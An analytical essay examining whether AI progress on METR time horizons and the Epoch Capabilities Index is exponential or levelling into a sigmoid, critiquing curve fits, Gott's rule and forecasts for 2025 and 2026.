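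The horizon doubled about every 80 days between GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and about every 113 days from then until Claude Opus 4.5. This apparent slowdown during 2025 may be due to the flat stretch, where a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. The earlier rise, from 5 minutes to an hour, crossed most of that stretch, while the later rise took place entirely above it. The 89-day doubling time since 2024 is probably too short for the same reason, and the November estimate of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is a better guide to recent progress.

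However, the flat stretch makes the earlier pause more convincing. GPT-4 and GPT-4o both had horizons within that stretch, so even a modest improvement in ability should have separated them clearly.

At fairly regular intervals, models thus became able to do tasks that took people twice as long, without becoming twice as capable in any other sense. On a scale of difficulty, the same progress is closer to a straight line. A plateau would appear on either scale as slower progress, and neither shows one between mid-2024 and the end of 2025. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* finds four curves that fit the data equally well but give very different forecasts.

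It is also uncertain whether task lengths double in everyday work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from index scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would not affect the doubling time, but Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. This record covers only four months at one company, and messy research work differs greatly from METR's self-contained tasks. Still, the finding is a good reason not to read the chart as a forecast of how long AI can work unsupervised.

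### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index shows a similar pattern using very different data. According to Epoch AI, the best score among reasoning models has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with about 6 points a year among other models. The first figure is the slope of a straight line through the 13 reasoning models that set a record on release, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The second comes from 10 models, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

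Reasoning models also started higher, with a trend line almost 5 points above the other in September 2024. That gap equals about nine months of progress at the slower rate.

The contrast between 14 and 6 overstates how much reasoning mattered, because the slower trend averages two very different years. The best score without reasoning barely moved between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, then rose by 11 points in the following year, to GPT-4.5. So models without reasoning were also improving quickly in 2024, while the press was reporting diminishing returns. Epoch AI cautioned in an earlier report that progress on tasks whose answers are hard to check may not have sped up when reasoning models arrived.

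Reasoning models show no sign of a slowdown up to June 2026. The best score rose from 136.6 for o1-mini to 150.0 for GPT-5 in 11 months, then to 162.5 for Claude Fable 5 in the next 10. Both rates are just under 15 points a year.

Progress was much less even over shorter periods. GPT-5 Pro, released in October 2025, scored only 0.3 points more than GPT-5 did in August, and the record did not move again until Gemini 3 Pro raised it by almost 3 points in mid-November. Taken alone, the three months after GPT-5's release looked like a plateau. None of the models released in the two months after Claude Fable 5 beat it, and by mid-August 2026 the record was 2 points below the trend line, though still within Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval. Gaps this long are to be expected when the frontier advances one release at a time.

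The index and the time horizon can also be checked against each other. Ho and colleagues found that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about 4.5 points on the published index. At 14 points a year, the horizon should double every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6. At 6 points a year, it would take about nine months. This agreement makes it less likely that the trend comes from a quirk of either method, though the measures are not fully independent, since both rely heavily on programming and other tasks that computers can grade.

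### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Epoch AI's index covers only models that outsiders can test. In 2026, Anthropic also let METR look at results from its unreleased models. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent 11 weeks examining the company's data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR published its conclusions on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

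METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved at well-specified tasks about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 to October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR called the estimate highly uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. AP (2026) summarized the finding a little more broadly, as Anthropic developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

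The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4.

METR offers two explanations for that drop. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later growth. In that case, 1.4 is the better estimate. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, in which case the competitors' scores are less trustworthy than Anthropic's.

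Epoch AI's public scores support only a small acceleration, and even that depends on the starting date. The best score rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 18 points a year from then to June 2026. If the dividing line is August 2025, when GPT-5 was released, the rates are about 16 before and 15 after. The public scores are good evidence that progress did not slow, but poor evidence that its rate doubled. They also leave out the internal models, which matter most to METR's case. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump at Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate of progress, but that the internal models rule this out. Adding the latest internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

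Outsiders can't check much of the rest. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still share its overall conclusions, and it listed the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. Mowshowitz infers that the full case is stronger than the published one. He may be right, but METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

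The cause of the acceleration affects how long it might last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it. METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further over the next year.

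Some readers drew different trend lines through the same points. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) first removed METR's lines, concerned that they framed the data too strongly. Two of the internal models had the same dates as public ones, and their scores differed by only 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay took these to be versions of the same pretrained models. If so, they add little independent evidence of a trend. Claude Mythos is also in a larger model class than Claude Opus, so a line through both mixes an increase in size with progress over time.

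After leaving out the medium-sized Sonnet models, dprkay found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one fitted the data quite well. This is consistent with METR's conclusion that a jump alone is not enough, but it attributes less of the gain to a lasting change of pace. The difference matters a lot for forecasts, because a company benefits only once from moving to a larger class of model, whereas a steeper slope adds to the gain every year. Twelve months of scores are too few to tell how much each contributed.

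## How can a sigmoid be told apart from exponential growth?

If a year of scores is too short to distinguish a one-off jump from a steeper slope, it is also too short to distinguish an exponential from the early part of a sigmoid. The two curves diverge clearly only after the sigmoid's inflection point. Any claim to distinguish them earlier relies on choices made in fitting the curve or on evidence from outside the data.

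### Why early data cannot decide

A logistic curve starts out as the exponential L × exp(r(t − t0)). If k doubling times of that exponential remain before the inflection point, dividing the first curve by the second gives

ratio = 1 / (1 + 2^(−k))

| Doubling times from inflection point | Logistic curve as a share of its ceiling | Logistic curve as a share of the exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 5 before | 3% | 0.97 |
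| 3 before | 11% | 0.89 |
| 2 before | 20% | 0.80 |
| 1 before | 33% | 0.67 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 |
| 1 after | 67% | 0.33 |
| 2 after | 80% | 0.20 |

According to METR (2026), the error in a time horizon is often a factor of two in either direction. A model measured at the inflection point would therefore be only at the edge of the error range around the exponential. Three doubling times earlier, the 11% gap between the sigmoid and the exponential would be too small to detect.

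Even this understates the problem, because it assumes that the analyst already knows the exponential, when in practice they have to estimate it from the same data. Five perfect measurements of a logistic curve, taken one doubling time apart and ending at the inflection point, would be 5.9%, 11.1%, 20%, 33.3% and 50% of the ceiling. The best exponential through them, fitted on a logarithmic scale, has a doubling time 29% longer than the original one and misses every point by less than 9%. The slowdown appears as a lower growth rate. Two of the original doubling times after the last measurement, however, the fitted exponential is twice as high as the logistic curve, and after another two it is five times as high. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, METR's latest estimate, the twofold gap would take about seven months to appear.

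Having many models helps because some of the errors average out. Comparisons between models are also more precise than the published ranges suggest. METR points out that its ranges show how much an estimate might change with an entirely new set of tasks, but most models have taken the same ones. The newest models, which matter most for detecting a slowdown, benefit least from these shared tasks because their horizons depend on a few long tasks that hardly affect the older models' estimates.

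The problem also arises outside AI. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) examines the curves that researchers fit to epidemics, populations and the spread of technologies. These curves often match past data closely but forecast poorly unless the data cover both sides of the inflection point. Data from the growth phase contain little information about whatever will later slow the growth.

### The choices behind a fitted curve

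The scale on which an analyst measures errors determines how much each model influences the fit. Suppose a curve misses Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 5.3 hours by 20% and gives GPT-4 a horizon of 7 minutes instead of 3.5. On a linear scale, the errors are 64 minutes and 3.5 minutes, so after squaring, the first counts about 330 times as much as the second. On a logarithmic scale, the squared error for GPT-4 counts 14 times as much as the one for Claude Opus 4.5. A fit on the linear scale therefore depends mostly on the last few models, whose horizons are the least certain. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes can also make steady improvement look like a slowdown on either scale.

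The ceiling matters even more. On a percentage score, the analyst knows it in advance, apart from any faulty questions. On a measure without a maximum, the data have to supply it. Three equally spaced values a, b and c are enough to determine a logistic curve that starts from zero, and its ceiling is

L = (b²(a + c) − 2abc) / (b² − ac)

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 came out roughly six months apart, with horizons of 1 hour, 3.6 hours and 12 hours. The table shows how changing only the last horizon affects the sigmoid's ceiling.

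| Horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Where the figure comes from | Ceiling of the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours 11 minutes | METR's estimate without the public tasks | 9 hours |
| 9 hours | METR's refit with every short task counted as solved | 16 hours |
| 12 hours | METR's published estimate | 85 hours |
| 13 hours | One hour more than the published estimate | None, since growth is faster than exponential |

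In the first row, AI had already passed the inflection point, while in the third it was still far short of it. All four values lie well within METR's error range of 5.3 to 66 hours. Kinniment and colleagues measured 27 hours in November 2026, which is above the first two ceilings, although they used different tasks.

METR gives this sensitivity as one reason for not fitting a logistic curve to its data. Its other reason is that it has seen no evidence of growth slowing. This second reason is weaker, because even logistic growth would show little sign of slowing until it was close to the inflection point.

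These three-point curves also show why a good fit can be worthless. A logistic curve has three adjustable numbers, or parameters, so it can pass exactly through any three points that allow such a curve. Each extra parameter lets a curve follow the noise more closely. METR found this when it compared ways of estimating a single model's horizon. Its standard method gives each AI model its own slope, but a version with one slope for all models better predicted results on families of tasks left out of the fit, because the separate slopes had added more noise than information.

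Analysts must also decide which models count as frontier models. Including every release lets small and cheap models pull the curve down, but including only record-setters leaves few data points. For example, METR's January 2026 update re-estimated 14 models, of which 11 had set records. The starting date also matters, because a series that begins in 2023 includes that year's pause and the rebound after it, while one that begins in mid-2024 includes neither.

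In-sample error measures how closely a curve follows the points used to fit it, and it tends to favour flexible curves. Ge and colleagues used it for their sigmoid because there were so few models. An out-of-sample test fits the curve to part of the data and checks its predictions against the rest. To test a forecast, the held-out data should be the latest, since predicting a missing point in the middle of a series is much easier than predicting the next one.

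### Two fits with the wrong ceiling

Ethan Mollick's exponential for GPQA Diamond had no ceiling, although the score cannot exceed 100%. The curve reached 100% at the end of 2025, and his chart shows it as flat after that. His curve for GDPval, which compares models' work with that of human experts, had the same problem. *Large language models are not improving exponentially* calculates from the curve's 237-day doubling time that it would pass 100% around 21 April 2026. The curve fit the data closely, but there were only five data points. Mollick conceded in a post on X that he technically meant logistic improvement.

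Eight scores in a row fell below his GPQA curve, which suggests that the curve had the wrong shape, because scores should scatter on both sides of a curve with the right one. Converting the scores to log-odds before fitting would have avoided this problem.

The opposite mistake is to estimate the ceiling from the data when the test's design already sets it. One commenter on an AI forum fitted S-curves with free ceilings to four benchmark rankings, and all of them levelled off below 80%. Taken literally, this would mean that more than a fifth of each test was impossible. The commenter thought that share far too high and took the low ceilings as a sign that progress was slowing. The commenter named only one of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, where the best published score had reached 80.9% by early 2026 despite the test's many faulty problems. The best scores on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2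 have passed 95%. A fitted ceiling is likely to be low whenever a few new models in a row happen to disappoint.

The same commenter proposed a better check, which is to compare how long scores take to rise from 10% to 50% and from 50% to 90%. If a test's tasks are spread evenly around a middle difficulty and models improve steadily, the two periods should be equal. A slowdown would lengthen the second. On ARC-AGI-2, the best score took about seven months to rise from 3% to 54% and another nine to reach 95%. The second period was slightly longer, but one test is only weak evidence, and a few faulty puzzles could produce the same effect. The check would become useful if someone applied it to many benchmarks together.

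### Four trends that fit equally well

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fitted four curves to METR's results up to GPT-5.2. METR first estimates each model's horizon and then draws a line through the horizons. The reanalysis instead used an item response model to estimate the models' abilities, the tasks' difficulties and the trend all at once. The analysis was Bayesian, meaning it began with a range of plausible values for each unknown and narrowed those ranges using the data.

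In this model, difficulty rises with the logarithm of the time a task takes people, so a linear rise in ability corresponds to exponential growth in task length. The table gives the average predicted date at which the 50% horizon reaches each length, with the 95% range in brackets.

| Trend in ability | Tasks of one month | Tasks of 125 years |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
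| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which can bend either way | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Saturating, an S-curve with a ceiling | Almost never | Almost never |

All four matched the data about equally well. The straight line implied a doubling time of 4.3 months, close to METR's own figure at the time. When the power law was free to bend either way, it bent upwards, which is some evidence against a gradual slowdown but not against a ceiling, because the S-curve fitted just as well. Later progress has not settled whether there is a ceiling, because the S-curve levels off somewhere below a month of work (roughly 160 hours) and METR's latest measurement is only 27 hours.

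As the essay acknowledges, the date ranges are too narrow because they were calculated as if the human times were exact. Some of the raw data needed to account for uncertainty in those times was unavailable.

A METR researcher replied that METR's records went back to 2019, and that a straight line or a slightly accelerating power law would probably fit the whole period best. The author then added the older models, but the four trends still fitted almost equally well. The data had a kink that no single smooth curve followed well. Korenblit, a data science undergraduate, later fitted a line with one bend, in early 2024. The line was nearly eight times as steep after the bend as before it, but it fitted barely better than a straight line, and Korenblit called the result "a lean, not a clear win".

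If such a large change of slope hardly improves the fit, this way of comparing trends is not very sensitive. The likely reason is that the standard score estimates how well a statistical model predicts individual results when they are left out one at a time. An AI model's performance on the other 200 or so tasks is enough to show its ability, so the trend over time adds almost nothing to the prediction. The near-tie is therefore weak evidence about which trend would have best forecast the next AI model's performance.

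### Epoch AI's forecasting test

In April 2026, Epoch AI tested how well eight curves forecast AI progress. It fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, measured the errors in the curve's predictions for the following six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The first forecasts started from January 2024 for the time horizon and from June 2024 for the Epoch Capabilities Index. The test also covered a combined index of mathematics benchmarks and WeirdML V2, on which models get five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools.

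On the time horizon, the index and the mathematics measure, the best forecasts came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several accelerating curves did almost as well on some measures, so Epoch AI could not determine an exact rate. On WeirdML V2, a single straight line was best. Developers may have had less reason to train models for such restricted conditions, but a change of pace would also be hard to detect because only about a year of data predates reasoning models.

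Epoch AI prepared the data in four ways to check that the results did not depend on its definition of the frontier. One version kept only record-setting models, another kept the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the other two used daily values. Epoch AI also dropped individual observations to see whether a different curve would fit best. The main conclusions held in all of these checks.

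None of the eight curves levels off, however, and most of them could not have slowed down at all.

| Curve | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|
| One straight line | No |
| Separate straight lines for reasoning models and others | Yes, if reasoning models improved more slowly than the others |
| Straight line with at most one bend | Yes |
| Logarithmically accelerating line, quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbola | No, because Epoch AI allowed them only to accelerate or, in some cases, stay straight |

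The two that could have shown a slowdown are enough to answer whether reasoning models brought a jump in scores followed by slower growth, as Newport's comparison with tuning a car would suggest. If they had, the second of the two separate lines would have been flatter than the first, but it was steeper.

A slowdown that began during 2025 would have been much harder to find. All reasoning models share one straight line, which cannot bend, and the bend in the single-bend line would probably have fallen at the larger change in 2024. Adding a second bend or a logistic curve to the list would have fixed this, although a curve with so many parameters might have forecast badly from so few points. The separate lines also benefit from hindsight, since a forecaster in early 2024 did not know that reasoning models were coming. Epoch AI's study is good evidence that progress sped up after 2023, but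 it was not designed to detect an approaching ceiling. Later results are better evidence on that question, and the index kept rising at about the same rate until at least June 2026.

### Do forecasters expect slowdowns too early?

When several curves fit the data, people often argue that every exponential eventually becomes a sigmoid. Scott Alexander agrees in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, but says this principle can't be used to predict when growth will slow. He collects cases in which experts predicted a slowdown too early. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that falling birth rates would level off, but in many countries they kept falling at the same pace. The *World Energy Outlook*, an annual report by the International Energy Agency, kept predicting that growth in solar power was about to flatten. His third case is the sigmoid of Ge and colleagues.

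Alexander picked these cases because the forecasts failed, so they show that the mistake is possible but not how common it is. Measuring its frequency would require a list of forecasts compiled before anyone knew the results, including exponentials that people extended too far. Alexander does give one example of a trend that levelled off. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of technology, such as propellers and turbojets, each of which improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. After the last one reached about 3,500 km/h, nobody had enough reason to pay for a successor, and the record has stood ever since.

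The airspeed example closely parallels the argument about pretraining and reasoning. Each method may follow its own sigmoid while the overall trend continues, but only if a new method arrives in time. An engineer could have predicted the limit on airspeed by understanding ramjets, but not from the curve alone.

When nobody understands the process behind a trend, Alexander recommends Lindy's law, under which a trend is expected to last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI scaling from 2019, so by this rule it should last about another seven years, with a 22% chance of ending within two. The astronomy paper *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) cites a similar defence by Ord, who argues that many different mechanisms produce the pattern and that the rule is useful when little is known about lifespans.

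The formula behind the 22% is known as Gott's rule, after the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott. If something has lasted for a time A, the chance that it lasts at least a further time F is

P = A / (A + F)

For a trend that has lasted seven years, the probability P that it lasts at least two more is 7/9, or 78%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 22%. Seven more years is the median, meaning the trend has an even chance of lasting at least that long. Alexander calls this the average, but the average under this formula is infinite.

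The answer depends heavily on when the trend began. Alexander himself argues that the expected wait for the next change should equal the time since the trend last changed shape. Epoch AI's and Korenblit's analyses date that last change to 2024. If so, the trend is two years old and has a 50% chance of changing within the next two years, rather than 22%. That change could be another acceleration rather than a plateau.

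Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, disputes the usual justification for Gott's rule, which is that an observer is unlikely to arrive at a special moment, so any point in a phenomenon's life is equally likely. Caves accepts that this holds across a large group of things of unknown age. But once a particular thing's age is known, the forecast depends entirely on prior beliefs about how long such things last. Gott's formula is correct only for someone who believes that durations have no typical scale.

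To make the point, Caves collected the ages of 24 dogs and picked out the six that were over ten years old. By Gott's rule, each had an even chance of living to twice its age. Caves offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each dog, at two-to-one odds, that it would die sooner, but Gott declined. By 2008 all six had died, and Caves would have won every bet.

AI progress is less well understood than the life of a dog, but it has known time scales. Data centres take a certain time to build, and investors can multiply their spending only so many times. Alexander accepts that models based on such time scales are better than his rule where they exist, and says that forecasters who use them expect scaling to continue at its current rate for another few years. People also probably don't ask about a plateau at random moments. They are more likely to ask after a disappointing release, when the chance of a real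 change may be higher than usual. The rule is therefore a reasonable reply to someone who predicts an imminent peak without giving a reason, but a poor basis for a number such as 22%.

A forecast based on a mechanism is easier to test. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It reasoned that developers had been rapidly increasing the share of their computing power used for reinforcement learning, and that they could not keep doing so once the share was large. METR's estimate in November 2026 was still about tenfold a year, so the slowdown had not arrived by then, but the prediction also covers 2027.

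### How forecasts for 2025 and 2026 turned out

Recent forecasts offer a more direct track record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared his own predictions and those of AI researchers, company leaders and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record on geopolitical questions) with what happened over the following 18 months. The table adds two predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 that depicts very rapid progress.

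| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
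| SWE-bench Verified | *AI 2027*: 85% by the end of August 2025 | About 75% |
| METR's 80% time horizon | *AI 2027*: 4 hours at the end of 2025 | About 42 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 |

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Corrections to FrontierMath raised its scores, which may explain part of the surprise on that benchmark, but no similar correction applies to an open problem.

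Forecasts that were too fast mostly assumed that progress would accelerate well beyond the existing trend. In August 2025, commenters on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that SWE-bench scores and time horizons were both far below the *AI 2027* curves. Greenblatt's fast scenario, an eight-hour horizon by that month, also proved too fast. Faulty problems explain part of the miss on SWE-bench, since the target of 85% was about as high as a model could legitimately score, but they don't explain the miss on time horizons. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the speed in *AI 2027*. He also thinks his own revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may prove too high, and he was right to expect no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

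Todd says he forecast slow progress because he could not tell in early 2025 whether the faster pace since 2024 would last. He often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. That was a sensible hedge, close to what someone expecting a sigmoid would have forecast, but progress stayed on the faster trend.

Cotra made the opposite adjustment in March 2026, raising her end-of-year forecast from 24 hours to more than 100 after METR published its 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. Getting from 12 hours to 100 in ten months would take a doubling every 3.3 months, which was plausible if the starting point was right. She also had evidence that the model had solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. METR's November figure of 27 hours suggests that the revision made her forecast worse. In an informal poll, about a dozen METR staff had given, on average,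 a 68% chance that the horizon would exceed 16 hours by the end of 2026 and, in a separate question, a 29% chance that it would exceed 32. The November figure falls between those two thresholds.

For 2025 and 2026, extending the recent trend worked better than expecting either a slowdown or a sharp acceleration. This is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because nearly all of them concern the same companies and the same 18 months. A single cause, such as the success of reinforcement learning, could have made most of the forecasts of slow progress wrong at once. Extending the airspeed trend would also have produced a similar record until the year that trend stopped.

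## Does the best-known sigmoid fit show that growth has peaked?

The best-known sigmoid fitted to AI progress does not show that growth has peaked, because it levels off at a time horizon that models soon exceeded. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, used it to argue that METR's data did not support exponential growth and that the time horizon had passed its inflection point on 6 June 2025. The paper's second argument, that reasoning gave AI a temporary boost, is harder to dismiss.

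### What METR had said about sigmoids

The paper was a reply to Kwa and colleagues, who had fitted an exponential to METR's horizons and compared it with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. According to Ge and colleagues, METR had also fitted a sigmoid and ruled out an early plateau because the estimated inflection point was far in the future.

METR's own wording is more cautious, at least in the version of its paper that includes o3. Kwa and colleagues wrote that because growth showed no sign of levelling off, nobody could predict whether or when it would plateau. They also thought a dozen frontier models were too few to support a curve with more parameters.

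METR reported that its exponential explained 98% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon but, as Ge and colleagues pointed out, gave no comparable figure for a logistic curve.

### A curve fitted in minutes

To fill the gap, they took METR's horizons for 15 models that had advanced the frontier, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted

h = γ · σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

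Here h is the 50% time horizon in minutes, d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The two δ values set the steepness of the curve and the date of its inflection point. A numerical search chose the values that minimized the mean squared error, which is the squared gap in minutes between the curve and each model's horizon, averaged over the models. The error was 27 for the sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential. The square roots of these errors give a typical miss of about 5 minutes for the sigmoid and 18 minutes for the exponential.

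The comparison is biased towards the sigmoid. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, so only the sigmoid was optimised for the measure used to judge both curves. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not fair.

As with any fit in minutes, the latest models also influence the curve most. A 10% miss on GPT-5's 137 minutes adds about 188 to the squared error, while missing GPT-4's 5 minutes altogether adds only 25. The paper doesn't state the curve's ceiling, but we can estimate it roughly because a logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point. tdo lists METR's original estimates for the middle of 2025 as 92 minutes for o3, released in April, and 110 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. If the curve passed between those values at its inflection point on 6 June, its ceiling was between 184 and 220 minutes.

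The table below uses a ceiling of 200 minutes and a steepness chosen so that the curve passes through o1's 39-minute horizon in December 2024. The real fit will differ slightly.

| Model | METR's original estimate | Reconstructed sigmoid | Squared error | Wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 0.001 | more than 8,000 |
| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 22 seconds | 21 | 13 |
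| GPT-4o | 9 minutes | 9 minutes | 0.1 | 1.03 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 81 minutes | 130 | 1.14 |
| Grok 4 | 110 minutes | 113 minutes | 7 | 1.02 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 123 minutes | 183 | 1.11 |

To match the models of 2024 and 2025, the early part of the sigmoid has to double about every 90 days, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found a doubling time of about seven months over the whole period. Extending the 90-day pace back to 2019 gives GPT-2 a horizon of a fraction of a millisecond, which is far too low but adds only a thousandth to the squared error. The sigmoid therefore describes roughly the last 18 months of the data and provides very little evidence about the six-year trend it was meant to challenge.

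Working in minutes has some merit. Someone planning for AI's effects on jobs may care more about how many hours of work a model can do than about how many times that number has doubled, and GPT-2's two-second horizon hardly matters for that. But the horizons are not known to within minutes. METR said in its January 2026 note that it makes little sense to care whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The error is about a factor of two in either direction, so GPT-5's true horizon could have been one hour or four and a half, and a curve that typically passes within five minutes of such estimates is partly fitting noise.

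### Models passed the ceiling

On 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, about 1.4 times the ceiling of 200 minutes (3 hours and 20 minutes). The model is not among the 15 in the fit. The paper does not explain why, though the analysis may already have been under way by then.

Including it would have changed the result. GPT-5 came out 113 days after o3 and had a horizon of 137 minutes, 1.49 times as long as o3's. Percentage growth on a logistic curve that starts from zero always falls, so a model released another 113 days later would need a horizon below 137 × 1.49, or 204 minutes, to fit the curve. Claude Opus 4.5 came out almost exactly that long after GPT-5 with a horizon of 289 minutes, so no such curve can pass through all three points.

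Even a sigmoid that had already reached its ceiling of 200 minutes would have missed Claude Opus 4.5 by 89 minutes. That one miss would have raised the mean squared error from 27 to about 520. An exponential that doubled every seven months from GPT-5 onwards would have missed by a similar amount, predicting only 195 minutes. The new result was therefore evidence against both a slowdown and the steady seven-month trend. It was not strong evidence, because the error range ran from 1 hour 49 minutes, well below the ceiling, to more than 20 hours.

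METR switched to a larger task set in late January 2026, which complicates the comparison. On the new set, o3's horizon was 2 hours and GPT-5's was 3.6 hours. A curve between them would have been at about 2.7 hours on 6 June 2025, giving a ceiling of twice that, or 5.4 hours.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | Multiple of the estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | November 2025 | 4.8 hours | 1.4 |
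| Claude Opus 4.5, larger task set | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, larger task set | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version), larger task set | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | at least 2.9 |
| Best public models, new tasks | November 2026 | up to 27 hours | about 5 |

On the larger set, Claude Opus 4.5 was only just below the ceiling, so a defender of the sigmoid could still have called the result lucky. That is much harder to argue for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its estimate for that model on 20 February, eleven days after the date on the paper. The lower end of the error range, 5.3 hours, was about level with the ceiling, and the estimate was more than 7 hours even without the publicly available tasks. Astral Codex Ten put the paper first in its list of misidentified sigmoids, with a chart comparing the fitted curve with the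 next model released.

The errors in human timings that ErnestScribbler examined don't reconcile the curve with the later models, because a systematic error would change the curve's ceiling and those models' results by the same factor.

Ge and colleagues also suggested that growth might be linear. A straight line through o1 and GPT-5 rises by about two and a half hours a year and would have reached 5.4 hours by November 2026. Adjusting for the larger task set might raise that to a little over 8 hours, but Kinniment and colleagues measured up to 27 hours.

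### Two sigmoids multiplied together

The paper's other model treats reasoning as a separate technology that multiplies what a base model can do:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning are each sigmoids that rise from 0 to 1 over time, and reasoning is set to zero for a model that doesn't use it. If γ₁ is 60 minutes and γ₂ is 9, a fully developed base model has a horizon of 60 minutes without reasoning, 330 minutes when reasoning is half developed, and 600 minutes when reasoning is fully developed.

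Ge and colleagues think this is what happened to AI. On their account, base models improved exponentially as developers added data and made models larger, until that became too expensive. Reasoning then kept overall growth going, because a technology usually improves fastest soon after its introduction. The total alone would look like one long exponential.

They fitted this model to the AI models' successes and failures on individual tasks, rather than to already estimated horizons, and tried three shapes for the two components.

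| Model | Mean squared error, in minutes squared |
|---|---|
| Two components, each a sigmoid | 204 |
| Two components, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Two components, each an exponential | 2,875 |
| METR's single exponential | 340 |
| Single sigmoid | 27 |

The sigmoid version did much better than the exponential version, and this comparison is fairer than the earlier one because both were fitted the same way. But METR's single exponential did more than eight times better than the exponential version, which multiplies two exponentials together. That multiplication may explain the poor result, so the result is weak evidence about whether the horizon as a whole was growing exponentially.

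The estimated inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. The paper gives no error ranges for these dates, and the data contain little information about either. The last model in the fit that clearly lacks reasoning is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released on 22 October 2024, a month before the estimated inflection point for base models. Nearly all the later models are reasoning models, for which METR could observe only the combined result of the base model and reasoning. How the fit divides later gains between the two depends on the curve shapes the researchers assumed. The inflection point for reasoning is an extrapolation, because it falls more than six months after the last model in the data.

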